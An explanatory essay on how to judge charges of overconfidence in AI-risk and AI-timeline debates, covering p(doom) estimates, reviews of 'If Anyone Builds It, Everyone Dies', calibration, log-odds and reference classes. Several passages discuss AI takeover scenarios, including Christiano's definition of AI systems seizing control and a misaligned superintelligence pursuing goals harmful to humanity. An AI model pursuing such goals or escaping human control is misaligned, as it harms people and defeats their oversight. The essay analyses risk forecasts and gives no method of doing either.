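# How to judge accusations of overconfidence in debates about AI risk and AI timelines

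## Who accuses whom of overconfidence about AI

Overconfidence is believing something more firmly than one's reasons justify. In debates about artificial intelligence, people accuse each other of it over whether advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, and over how soon AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work. A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 100%. A credence in such a catastrophe is nicknamed p(doom), and a forecast of when AI this capable will arrive is called a timeline. Estimates of p(doom) range from 0% to above 99%, and timelines range from next year to next century, so nearly everyone in the debate seems overconfident to someone else.

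Much of the recent dispute concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, published in September 2025. They write that if anyone uses anything like present techniques to build a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Several reviewers objected to their certainty. "The authors are overconfident in dismissing certain safety strategies," wrote a blogger in *Book review* (2025), who still thought the first part essential reading for anyone not yet worried. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) criticized Yudkowsky for telling the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus called that premature because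 nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals could seize power, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. Collier was harsher in *More Was Possible*, calling both authors "persistently unable to update their priors" because they reach the same conclusions about today's neural networks that Yudkowsky reached before 2008 about hand-coded programs.

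Sceptics of AI risk are accused of overconfidence too. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found that the book proves a fair bit less than it states, but also told readers who think the doomsday scenario impossible that "I do not think the evidence is on your side". *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which defends the book against the philosopher William MacAskill, makes the accusation more precisely. It argues that the hopeful view needs several things to be true at once, and that it "seems hard to be more than 90% confident in the whole conjunction", which leaves at least a 10% chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he had not argued against one. He has a point, because the argument may well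 persuade someone who puts the risk at 1% to raise it, but it gives no reason to go from 10% to 99.5%.

People are also accused of overconfidence about AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly polls a panel of AI experts. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert (half the panel guessed higher, half lower) expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. After newer results, the institute wrote that its median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress. A guess that turns out too low is an error, but it doesn't by itself show overconfidence. An expert who guessed 14% but thought 60% quite possible was wrong without being too sure. Critics seldom separate the several senses of "overconfident".

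### Claims about AI and claims about believers

A second-order claim is a claim about how well someone has formed a belief. For example, "Yudkowsky is too sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone" is a second-order claim about Yudkowsky, while "A superintelligence would kill everyone" is a claim about AI.

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI, disputes the book almost entirely on the subject of AI. It argues that living organisms, wars and elections are too complex for any mind to predict, so even a superhuman system would need slow experiments in the real world. It adds that such a system would start with far fewer resources than governments have, and that people could ask rival AI models for advice. Anyone who disagrees has to discuss biology, wars and computers, whereas someone told only "you are too sure" has no specific claims like these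 to answer.

An accusation of overconfidence also doesn't settle the underlying question about AI. The Guardian's critic, in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), listed failed predictions of catastrophe but conceded that one can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Likewise, someone may dismiss the danger for bad reasons and still be right that there will be no catastrophe.

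The accusation is still tempting, mostly because it is easy to make. It requires no knowledge of how neural networks learn, and "nobody can be that sure" applies as well to a person at 0.5% as to a person at 99.5%, since the two are equally certain. It also sounds modest and lets the accuser avoid giving a number. Kraus, for example, says it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory and too early for Yudkowsky's 99.5%, but gives no estimate in between. The three open questions about AI do give the accusation some substance, though.

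Most serious criticism mixes claims about the people being criticized with claims about AI. Collier says that the authors let in evidence when it suits them, but she also argues that the book's conclusion needs a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, that the authors barely argue for one, and that progress so far has followed fairly predictable trends. When a defender of the book objected in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier replied that her review had described the jump in too extreme a way, and that the story needs only "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. Critics can narrow a claim about AI, or about what an argument needs, in this way, but they can narrow the charge of being "too sure" only once somebody says how sure would have been right.

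The accusations also make the camps look more distinct than they are. Collier, for example, identifies as someone who seriously worries about superintelligent AI. A person who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% can seem reckless to some people and hysterical to others.

### The range of estimates in 2026

Whether a number is too high depends on what it measures, and the estimates in circulation measure different things.

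The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, earned mainly in geopolitics according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The survey defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists answered for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the probability of that at 62% by 2050 and the median superforecaster at 70%, so a low estimate for global catastrophe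 does not imply that someone thinks AI is harmless.

The latest large survey of AI researchers with published results is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. In October 2025, the organisers still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk then put the same question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. The models' agreement is weak evidence because they have probably absorbed the published polls.

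Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who led alignment work at OpenAI, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, with anyone who wanted to stop them as helpless as one individual against the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. A week later, he gave a number for the risk over the coming year in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) gives one for three years. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes higher figures from other researchers.

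| Who | When | What counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid. By 2030: 0.08% and 1% |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, reanalysis by Kauk | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
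| Paul Christiano, Patel and EconoTimes | November 2026 | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year; near 50% within three years if labs take no proactive steps |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, Understanding AI | 2025 | Things go "really really badly" | 25% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* | 2026 | Extinction, no end date | About 50% |
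| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, same source | September 2026 | Extinction within three years | Reportedly 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Several of these rows list a 10% risk, but for different events and over different periods. Either a takeover or a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity could happen without the other. A 10% risk each year for three years gives a total risk of 27%. A 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year, which fits Christiano's remark that the one-year risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions.

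Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known sceptic, but he is not alone. In the researchers' survey, the middle 90% of answers begins at 0%, so roughly 5% or more of respondents saw no risk at all.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, for every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance,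 with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% assigned to "who knows". Including that 20% gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date falls between 2050 and 2065. Christiano told Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, within a single year if nobody slows down.

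These dates vary greatly with the wording of the question and when it is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the researchers' median date for AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Asking instead about the full automation of labour shifted the median by more than 69 years. Individual forecasters also change their dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

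### The vocabulary of confidence

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 99.5% is odds of 199 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, a credence of 99.5% has log-odds of 2.3, 50% has 0, and 0.5% has −2.3.

Log-odds matter because evidence multiplies odds, and so adds to log-odds. Going from 2% to 10%, the distance between the panel's slow and rapid worlds, multiplies the odds by about 5.4, while going from 50% to 70% multiplies them by about 2.3. The first step is exactly twice as long in log-odds, although it is shorter in percentage points. A credence of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so no amount of evidence can shift it. Researchers who answered 0% were presumably rounding.

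Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims come true. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of 50 claims, about 40 should come true; if only 30 do, the forecaster was overconfident. Calibration describes a set of forecasts, but a single forecast can be graded by its log score, the base-10 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose one person gives an event 90% and another gives it 99.5%. If it happens, their scores are −0.046 and −0.002. If it does not, their scores are −1 and −2.3. The 99.5% forecast scores better on average only when the true chance is above about 97%.

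A base rate is how often something has happened among past cases of the same kind. If 2 of 40 earlier technologies that alarmed their own inventors had proved catastrophic (the figures are invented), the base rate would be 5%. Starting from a base rate is called taking the outside view, while taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case. The reviewer in The Argument finds three explicit premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets about 51% for all three. Much of the mutual accusation comes from people who start at 5% and people who start at 51% and think the other group's starting point is the mistake.

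Anyone who meets a charge of overconfidence, from either direction, can ask these questions in turn:

1. What exactly does the accuser say is wrong with the belief?
2. If the charge rests on a base rate, do the past cases resemble this one?
3. Would more doubt lower the estimate or raise it?
4. How many forecasts would it take to show bad calibration?
5. What does each side's record of past forecasts show?
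6. What is left of the charge if nobody can ever check the outcome?
7. How much do the believer's motives, habits and expertise count as evidence?
8. How far should anyone move towards people who disagree?

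## Pinning down what the accusation says

"Overconfident" has at least six meanings in these debates, and evidence for one of them often has no bearing on the others.

| What the accuser may mean | What would support it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The probability is far from 50% | The number itself | Nothing, but many sound beliefs are far from 50% |
| It is far from a sensible starting point | A starting point that both sides accept, and too little evidence to justify the distance | Strong evidence, or a better starting point |
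| The range is too narrow | Earlier ranges that missed the truth too often | Earlier ranges that held it as often as promised |
| The person won't revise | News that should have moved the estimate and didn't | A record of revisions, or a reason why the news was no surprise |
| The person is right less often than they say | A set of settled forecasts with too few successes | A set that matches the stated probabilities |
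| The evidence doesn't support that much confidence | A flaw in the reasoning, or evidence left out | Reasoning that survives the objection |

Psychologists usually distinguish three kinds of overconfidence, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. A student who got three of ten quiz questions right overestimates her score if she thinks she got five, and overplaces herself if she thinks she came top when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that your answer is accurate. To measure it, researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

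These faults don't always go together. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 short quizzes. On the hard quizzes, the students scored 0.71 out of 10 on average and thought they had scored 1.50, yet they also tended to think they had done worse than other people. On the easy ones, they underestimated their scores and thought they had beaten the others. So saying that psychologists have shown people to be overconfident doesn't help an accuser much.

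The natural charge against a timeline is overprecision, meaning that its range of dates is too narrow. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put 26 years between the dates by which they saw a 25% and a 75% chance. Someone whose corresponding dates are 2028 and 2030 claims to know much more about the timing.

Whether AI will kill everyone is a different sort of question, because it has only two answers. Moore and Healy point out that overestimation and overprecision cannot be separated on such questions. In their example, the question is whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and being too sure that it is a precious stone is the same as not being sure enough that it is a liqueur. Likewise, anyone who says that Yudkowsky is too sure of catastrophe is also saying that he should be surer of survival, which is a claim about AI.

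Moore and Healy's three kinds of overconfidence all compare a belief with the facts, and nobody has the facts about an AI catastrophe yet. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst 2023) gives a definition that doesn't require them, on which people are overconfident in a claim if their credence is closer to 0 or 1 than their evidence warrants. People can be right less often than they expect without being overconfident in this sense. Dorst imagines drawing one coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tossing it ten times. Before the first toss, the reasonable credence in heads is 60% for each toss, but either all ten will land heads or none will, so a reasonable person is bound to look badly calibrated. Similarly, a dozen forecasts about AI in 2030 could be right or wrong together if they all depend on whether progress keeps its pace.

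Dorst's definition assumes that there is some credence the person ought to have. Accusers need a rough idea of that credence to know that the person's actual one is too extreme.

A steady estimate is easy to confuse with an unwillingness to revise. Suppose two people each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. One has watched it land heads 500 times in 1,000, and the other knows nothing about it. If the next ten tosses are all heads, the first person should move to about 50.5%. The second, if every bias seemed equally likely at the start, should move to about 92%. Keeping the same estimate is a fault only if the accuser can name new evidence that should have changed it. Collier did name such evidence, citing the change from hand-coded programs to neural networks.

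### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

Both sides of a dispute about AI risk can accuse each other of overconfidence. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and objected to its authors' near-certainty. He put the risk that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, which he got by multiplying the chances that each of five possible safeguards fails. Max Harms, who researches alignment at MIRI, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the reviewer was more extreme than the average expert, but in the optimistic direction. Harms granted that it is fair to call Yudkowsky, one of the book's authors, overconfident. He added that anyone who puts the risk below 5%, assuming somebody builds a superintelligence, is "either overconfident or uninformed".

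If confidence means distance from 50%, Harms has a case:

| Credence in catastrophe | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | About 1 to 37 | −1.57 |
| 55% | 11 to 9 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 2.00 |

Someone who puts the chance of this catastrophe at 2.6% is 97.4% sure that it won't happen, which is further from even odds than being 95% sure that it will. Harms also suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares are arguably less confident than their reviewer. That doesn't fit Harms's own guess that Yudkowsky's credence is about 99%, which is further from even odds than 2.6%. According to Harms, Yudkowsky declines to give a number, partly because his estimates have been so unstable.

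A commenter under Harms's essay objected to measuring confidence this way. Suppose somebody gives an obscure AI blogger a 55% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election. That is close to even, but people would call it insanely overconfident because it is so far from any sensible starting point. If each of roughly 150 million eligible Americans starts with an equal chance, the evidence would have to multiply the blogger's odds by about 180 million to reach 55%. The commenter guessed that Bentham's Bulldog had meant confidence relative to a starting point. Harms called it a good point and promised to ask him.

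The answer then depends on where one starts:

| Starting credence | Evidence needed to reach 2.6% | Evidence needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 to 1 against catastrophe | 1,900 to 1 for it |
| 50% | 37 to 1 against | 99 to 1 for |
| 80% | 150 to 1 against | 25 to 1 for |

If both men started from the same probability, Yudkowsky has moved further than Bentham's Bulldog if it was below about 62%, and less far if it was above. Most people would start below 62%, though the surveyed researchers' median of 5% isn't a neutral starting point, because they had already weighed much of the evidence when they gave it. Harms offers an invented case in which Yudkowsky starts at 80% and Bentham's Bulldog at 0.2%, and the same evidence takes them to 99% and 5%. The arithmetic works, because the evidence multiplies each man's odds by about 25. In that case neither man would have misread the evidence,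 and they would disagree only because they started from different probabilities.

Another commenter thought that Bentham's Bulldog was plainly the less confident of the two, because he admits to being very unsure of his 2.6%. That is a claim about how willing he is to revise his estimate. Harms accepted that Bentham's Bulldog's view was probably less fixed than the authors', who regard their thesis as an easy call and have kept to it through many arguments.

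Part of the gap between 2.6% and 99% arises because the two estimates cover different scenarios. Harms's guess about Yudkowsky is for a world in which someone builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment. The 2.6% also covers worlds in which nobody builds one, or researchers solve alignment in time. On Bentham's Bulldog's own numbers, the risk in the world Harms describes is nearer 10%. Bentham's Bulldog also gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, and Harms says that deliberate misuse should count as doom. By that count, Bentham's Bulldog is probably already above the 5% line.

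### A person, a claim or a book

Calling someone an overconfident person implies that they are habitually overconfident, and psychologists disagree about whether people have such a habit. *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* (Li, Hale and Moore, 2025) reports on people who forecast baseball games, solved visual puzzles and guessed strangers' weights. Those who overestimated themselves on one task did not reliably do so on another. Overprecision was more consistent, with a correlation of around 0.7 across the tasks (1 would be a perfect match). But when the researchers asked about certainty in four different ways, the answers correlated at only 0.11 on average. *Individual differences in overconfidence* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2026), by contrast, reports a stable "core overconfidence" that all three kinds of overconfidence share and that correlates with traits such as narcissism.

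Even Lawson and colleagues accept that single measures of overconfidence tend to be only modestly related to one another. Critics have complained, for instance, that Yudkowsky is too sure of his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics. If they are right, that is some evidence about his habits but only weak evidence about his p(doom).

Harms defends the book mainly by separating a claim from the confidence a reader should have in it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that their title is true, but not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. Harms thinks that a non-expert who became as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading one short book would be making a mistake.

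A commenter agreed, but wrote that readers can fairly expect a book with that title to explain why catastrophe is almost certain, and that the introduction should have warned them if the full reasons would not fit. Someone else in the thread offered four headings from a longer MIRI statement: AI's abilities won't stop at the human level, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and building a superintelligence would be lethally dangerous. The commenter replied that a person could accept all four and still think the title had much more than a 1% chance of being false. That is right, because someone who gives each step a 95% probability, assuming the ones before it, ends up at 81% for all four. To reach 99%, each step needs about 99.75%.

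So Yudkowsky and Soares should have given their readers more argument than the book contains. That doesn't make the title false. Harms compares this to someone guessing, before there were telescopes, that other planets have moons. A bad argument for that guess would have given a listener no new reason to disbelieve it. Another commenter objected that when a leading expert writes a whole book and nothing in it is convincing, that does count against the thesis. It counts a little, since there are usually better arguments for a true thesis than for a false one. But this was a short book for the general public, and a difficult thesis could be true and still seem unproved in such a book.

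Harms would prefer to stop arguing about final numbers and discuss evidence instead. A commenter replied with the example of a person who thinks they have a 62% chance of being murdered within the year. Anyone who knows the murder rate can object to that number without hearing the person's reasons. Harms answered that this works because sane people share a starting point about murder, but they don't share one about AI. The commenter then supposed that the person had started from 50% because one of their two best friends had been murdered. The dispute is then about how much one death among two friends should count. The commenter has the better argument, because the strange number is what led to finding the mistake. An accuser can start with the number, as long as they go on to examine the reasoning behind it.

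### Accusing the people with low numbers

Sceptics' estimates can be as extreme as anyone's. *On Overconfidence* (2015), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a charity's online calculator that asked how likely dangerous superintelligence was within a century. The lowest available answer was 0.01%, and people complained that it was too high. One of them put the chance of human-level AI this century at perhaps one in a million or less.

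Alexander's reply begins with experiments on true-or-false trivia. People who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and people who said there was one chance in a million of a mistake were wrong about 5% of the time, or 50,000 times too often. He then notes that a million predictions, at 25 to a page, would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. To justify claiming a one-in-a-million chance of error, a person should expect to fill all those books with similar predictions about the next century's technology and get about one wrong.

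Alexander allows that a probability of one in a million is sometimes right. People can give that estimate for a lottery ticket because they know how lotteries work. Nobody has a comparable model of how technology will develop over a century, and the estimate also has to include the chance that the forecaster has chosen the wrong model. Alexander's example is genetic engineering. If there is a 1% chance that it produces people far cleverer than any so far, and a 1% chance that they would then invent human-level AI, that route alone contributes a probability of one in 10,000. Someone who says one in a million has implicitly ruled out that route, probably without having thought of it.

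From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* defends very low probabilities. The blogger objects to the assumption that any alarming possibility with some precedent deserves at least 1%, and argues that probabilities in large systems tend to be close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. Some properties of large random networks switch from almost never holding to almost always holding as the network passes a threshold. The blogger also argues that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down well before anything like superintelligence.

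The obvious answer is that the blogger's reasoning might be wrong, and that the chance of this sets a floor. The blogger replies that a large body of evidence should stand until someone finds contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. He or she puts a bare "you might be wrong" in the same category as arguments about God such as Pascal's wager.

This reply is weaker than the coin example makes it look. Twenty heads are so unlikely only because the coins are fair and independent. If there is one chance in a thousand that every coin has two heads, the chance of 20 heads is about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than with fair coins. Thresholds don't help either, unless one knows which side the world is on. Someone who doesn't know should give a middling credence, even if catastrophe is in fact almost certain or almost impossible. Someone at 99.99% could use the same argument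 just as well. That leaves the historical pattern, and it is disputable whether earlier revolutions are the right comparison. One reader asked why the extermination of the other human species by the cleverer *Homo sapiens* doesn't count as evidence.

Another reader, who gives AI catastrophe a low percentage, conceded to the blogger that they weren't sure whether the estimate came from good arguments for particular scenarios or only from a reluctance ever to write zero. People at 1% or 2% can ask themselves the same question. If their number comes only from that reluctance, it reflects a habit of rounding, and the blogger is right to object to it.

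### Restating the charge

On the business school podcast Here at Haas, Moore, who co-wrote the three-way division, advised asking people for numerical claims of confidence that could prove wrong. Accusers can follow the same rule by saying which claim they mean, which way the estimate should move, and how far.

Harms's charge then becomes "Your 2.6% for catastrophe from misaligned AI should be at least 5%." That asks Bentham's Bulldog to double his odds, a modest change that they could discuss one safeguard at a time. The charge Bentham's Bulldog makes against Yudkowsky becomes "Your credence of about 99%, given a superintelligence and no breakthrough in alignment, should be nearer 10%." That divides the odds by about 900, so the dispute can't be about tone or enthusiasm, and one of them must be badly wrong about something specific. Alexander's complaint could be "Your one in a million for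 human-level AI this century should be at least 1%." That multiplies the odds by 10,000, though a sceptic could accept it and still think human-level AI this century is very unlikely.

A timeline range can be too narrow at either end. "You are too sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032" might mean that 2045 deserves more weight, or that 2027 does. The accuser has to say which, because a later arrival would give people more time to prepare and an earlier one less.

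## Checking the reference class

Many critics who say that somebody's p(doom) should be 1% instead of 50% get the 1% from a base rate, such as that predictions of the end of the world have always failed or that new technologies have nearly always turned out fine. People who worry about AI cite other base rates, which suggest a much higher risk. Anyone who hears a charge of overconfidence should check whether the past cases behind it resemble AI.

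### One event, many classes

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a base rate comes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use car insurance to explain why choosing one is difficult. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, but "similar" could mean living in the same city, being the same age or owning the same type of car. Each group has its own accident rate, so the choice might change the prediction by a fifth. The choice is harder in politics, where one event can fit very different classes. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor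 think there is no suitable class.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It most obviously affects people who define probability as a frequency, since they need a group in which to count. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main theories of probability also face versions of it, unless they are too uninformative to guide anyone. People who treat a probability as a credence still have to decide which facts ought to constrain it, as *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also argues. Hájek partly solves the problem by treating every probability as relative to a class. The chance of an accident, given that the driver is 40 and lives in Leeds, has a definite value, but he concedes that his approach doesn't settle which of the many such values a person should act on.

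Insurers can manage the reference class problem because they make many predictions. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a forecaster who predicts many cases at once can use statistics to reduce the problem, but not to solve it for any individual case. The first superintelligence, if humanity builds one, will be a single case, so this approach doesn't solve the problem for forecasts about it.

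### Classes that reassure

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor reviews a century of failed predictions of apocalypse. Between the world wars, the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation. Later generations feared cobalt bombs that would irradiate the whole planet, mass famine in the 1970s, the exhaustion of metals, nuclear winter and an uninhabitable climate. In Landau-Taylor's account, specialists describe something that could happen in principle, some of them vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and most people lose interest after twenty or thirty years. He places AI next in this series, though he grants that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

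These predictions failed in different ways. Baldwin was right that another war would come and that bombers would destroy cities, but civilisation survived. Pollution eased because most wealthy countries required factories to clean up, and industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A warning of the form "this will ruin us unless we stop" has not failed if people stopped. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a warning of that form, so a fair count would leave out the dangers that people acted to remove.

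Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2024, complains that critics count only the false alarms. He points out that some prophecies of mass death came true, citing the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS, and that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who uses false alarms as a guide has to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander suspects that nobody has done the counting. His reply is stronger when "doom" means mass death than when it means human extinction, because no prediction of extinction has come true, and nobody would be alive to record one that did.

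Sceptics also put AI among ordinary commercial technologies, nearly all of which turned out well. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology like electricity and object to treating it like a separate species. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that it is deeply wrong to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. This disagreement is about AI itself, so counting past inventions can't settle it.

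Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI to electricity is also in tension with their view that extinction by AI has no reference class. They could say that electricity is a guide to how a technology spreads but not to the odds of extinction. But then a sceptic can't cite electricity to show that someone's p(doom) is too high.

Even "turned out well" is vague. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) lists dozens of base rates for superhuman AI, including the share of products with a serious defect. The figures for cars, drugs, meat and acceptable cancer risk range from 58.5% down to about 2 in 10 billion.

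### Classes that alarm

Some people who worry about AI reject the comparison with doomsday prophets, because most prophets knew nothing about the science they invoked. They compare the warnings about AI with other cases in which leading scientists warned that research in their own field could end humanity. The usual example is nuclear weapons, and it may be the only one. We also don't know yet how that case will end, since the weapons still exist.

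Another alarming class consists of capable species that displaced less capable ones. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The base rate depends on how widely one draws the class:

| Newly arrived species | Share of large animal species that died out, per arrival |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| All eight great apes | 6.25% |
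| All primates, about 450 species | 0.11% |

Every row is based on the same extinctions. Freitas-Groff knows of no other ape or primate that wiped out a species, so he divides the human figure by 8 or by 450. Whether to start from 50% or 0.11% depends on whether an advanced AI would be more like a human or a gorilla, which is most of what the two sides were already arguing about.

Freitas-Groff considers several objections to the comparison. One is that animals died from disease, hunting and over-harvesting, which might have nothing to do with AI. He answers that these are all cases of one species expanding without regard for its neighbours. Another, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that greater intelligence does not always bring control, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled their fate. A third is that people may get to design an AI, whereas mammoths had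 no influence over the design of humans.

People also compare building a safe superintelligence with first attempts at hard engineering, since first rockets tend to explode and new programs tend to crash. According to Palladium, Yudkowsky argues that researchers must get a superintelligence's goals exactly right on the first try. But engineers can usually learn from a failure and build again, so this reference class helps estimate how often first attempts fail, but not how often failure is final. Anyone who uses it has to argue separately that nobody would get a second try.

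### Classes for timelines

Sceptics about AI timelines use past forecasts of human-level AI as their reference class, and sum them up by saying that AI is always thirty years away. Specialists have several times believed that they were close, only for the field to enter an "AI winter" of lost enthusiasm. But after sixty-nine years of missed dates, a project that will succeed in the seventieth has the same record as one that never will. Also, if AI were always thirty years away, the expected date would move one year later every year. Instead, the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

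Forecasters with shorter timelines instead extend measured trends, such as the growth of computing power or test scores. Past forecasts can be checked to see how well that has worked. Some arguments sound like trends but don't involve a measurement. In comments that MIRI published in 2021, Nate Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%, partly because the gap between the AI of 1970 and the AI of 2021 seemed plausibly larger than the gap still to close. Although the first gap is a matter of history, the size of the second is a judgement about what AI still lacks.

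### What an empty record is worth

Suppose both sides agree on a reference class that contains no catastrophes. The plain base rate is then 0%, which would imply that a catastrophe is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. If there have been *n* cases and *s* of them were catastrophes, the rule puts the chance that the next one will be a catastrophe at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Using the rule means assuming that every case has the same unknown chance of catastrophe, that the cases are independent, and that every value of that chance from 0% to 100% was equally likely before any cases were observed. The rule gives the average of the possible values, weighted by how well each fits the record. This equals the share of catastrophes after adding two imaginary cases to the real ones, one a catastrophe and one not.

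| Class | Real cases, all without catastrophe | Rule's estimate | Middle 90% of possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed prophecies (an invented count) | 200 | 1/202, about 0.5% | 0.03% to 1.5% |
| The same prophecies, if they amount to only 10 independent cases | 10 | 1/12, about 8% | 0.5% to 24% |
| Leading scientists' warnings: nuclear weapons | 1 | 1/3, about 33% | 2.5% to 78% |
| No past cases | 0 | 1/2 | 5% to 95% |

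The only case in the class is one without a catastrophe, and it lowered the estimate from 50% to 33%, so the 33% is not evidence that scientists' warnings are often right. Two of the three cases in the calculation are imaginary, including the only catastrophe. The range from 2.5% to 78% better describes what can be learned from one case.

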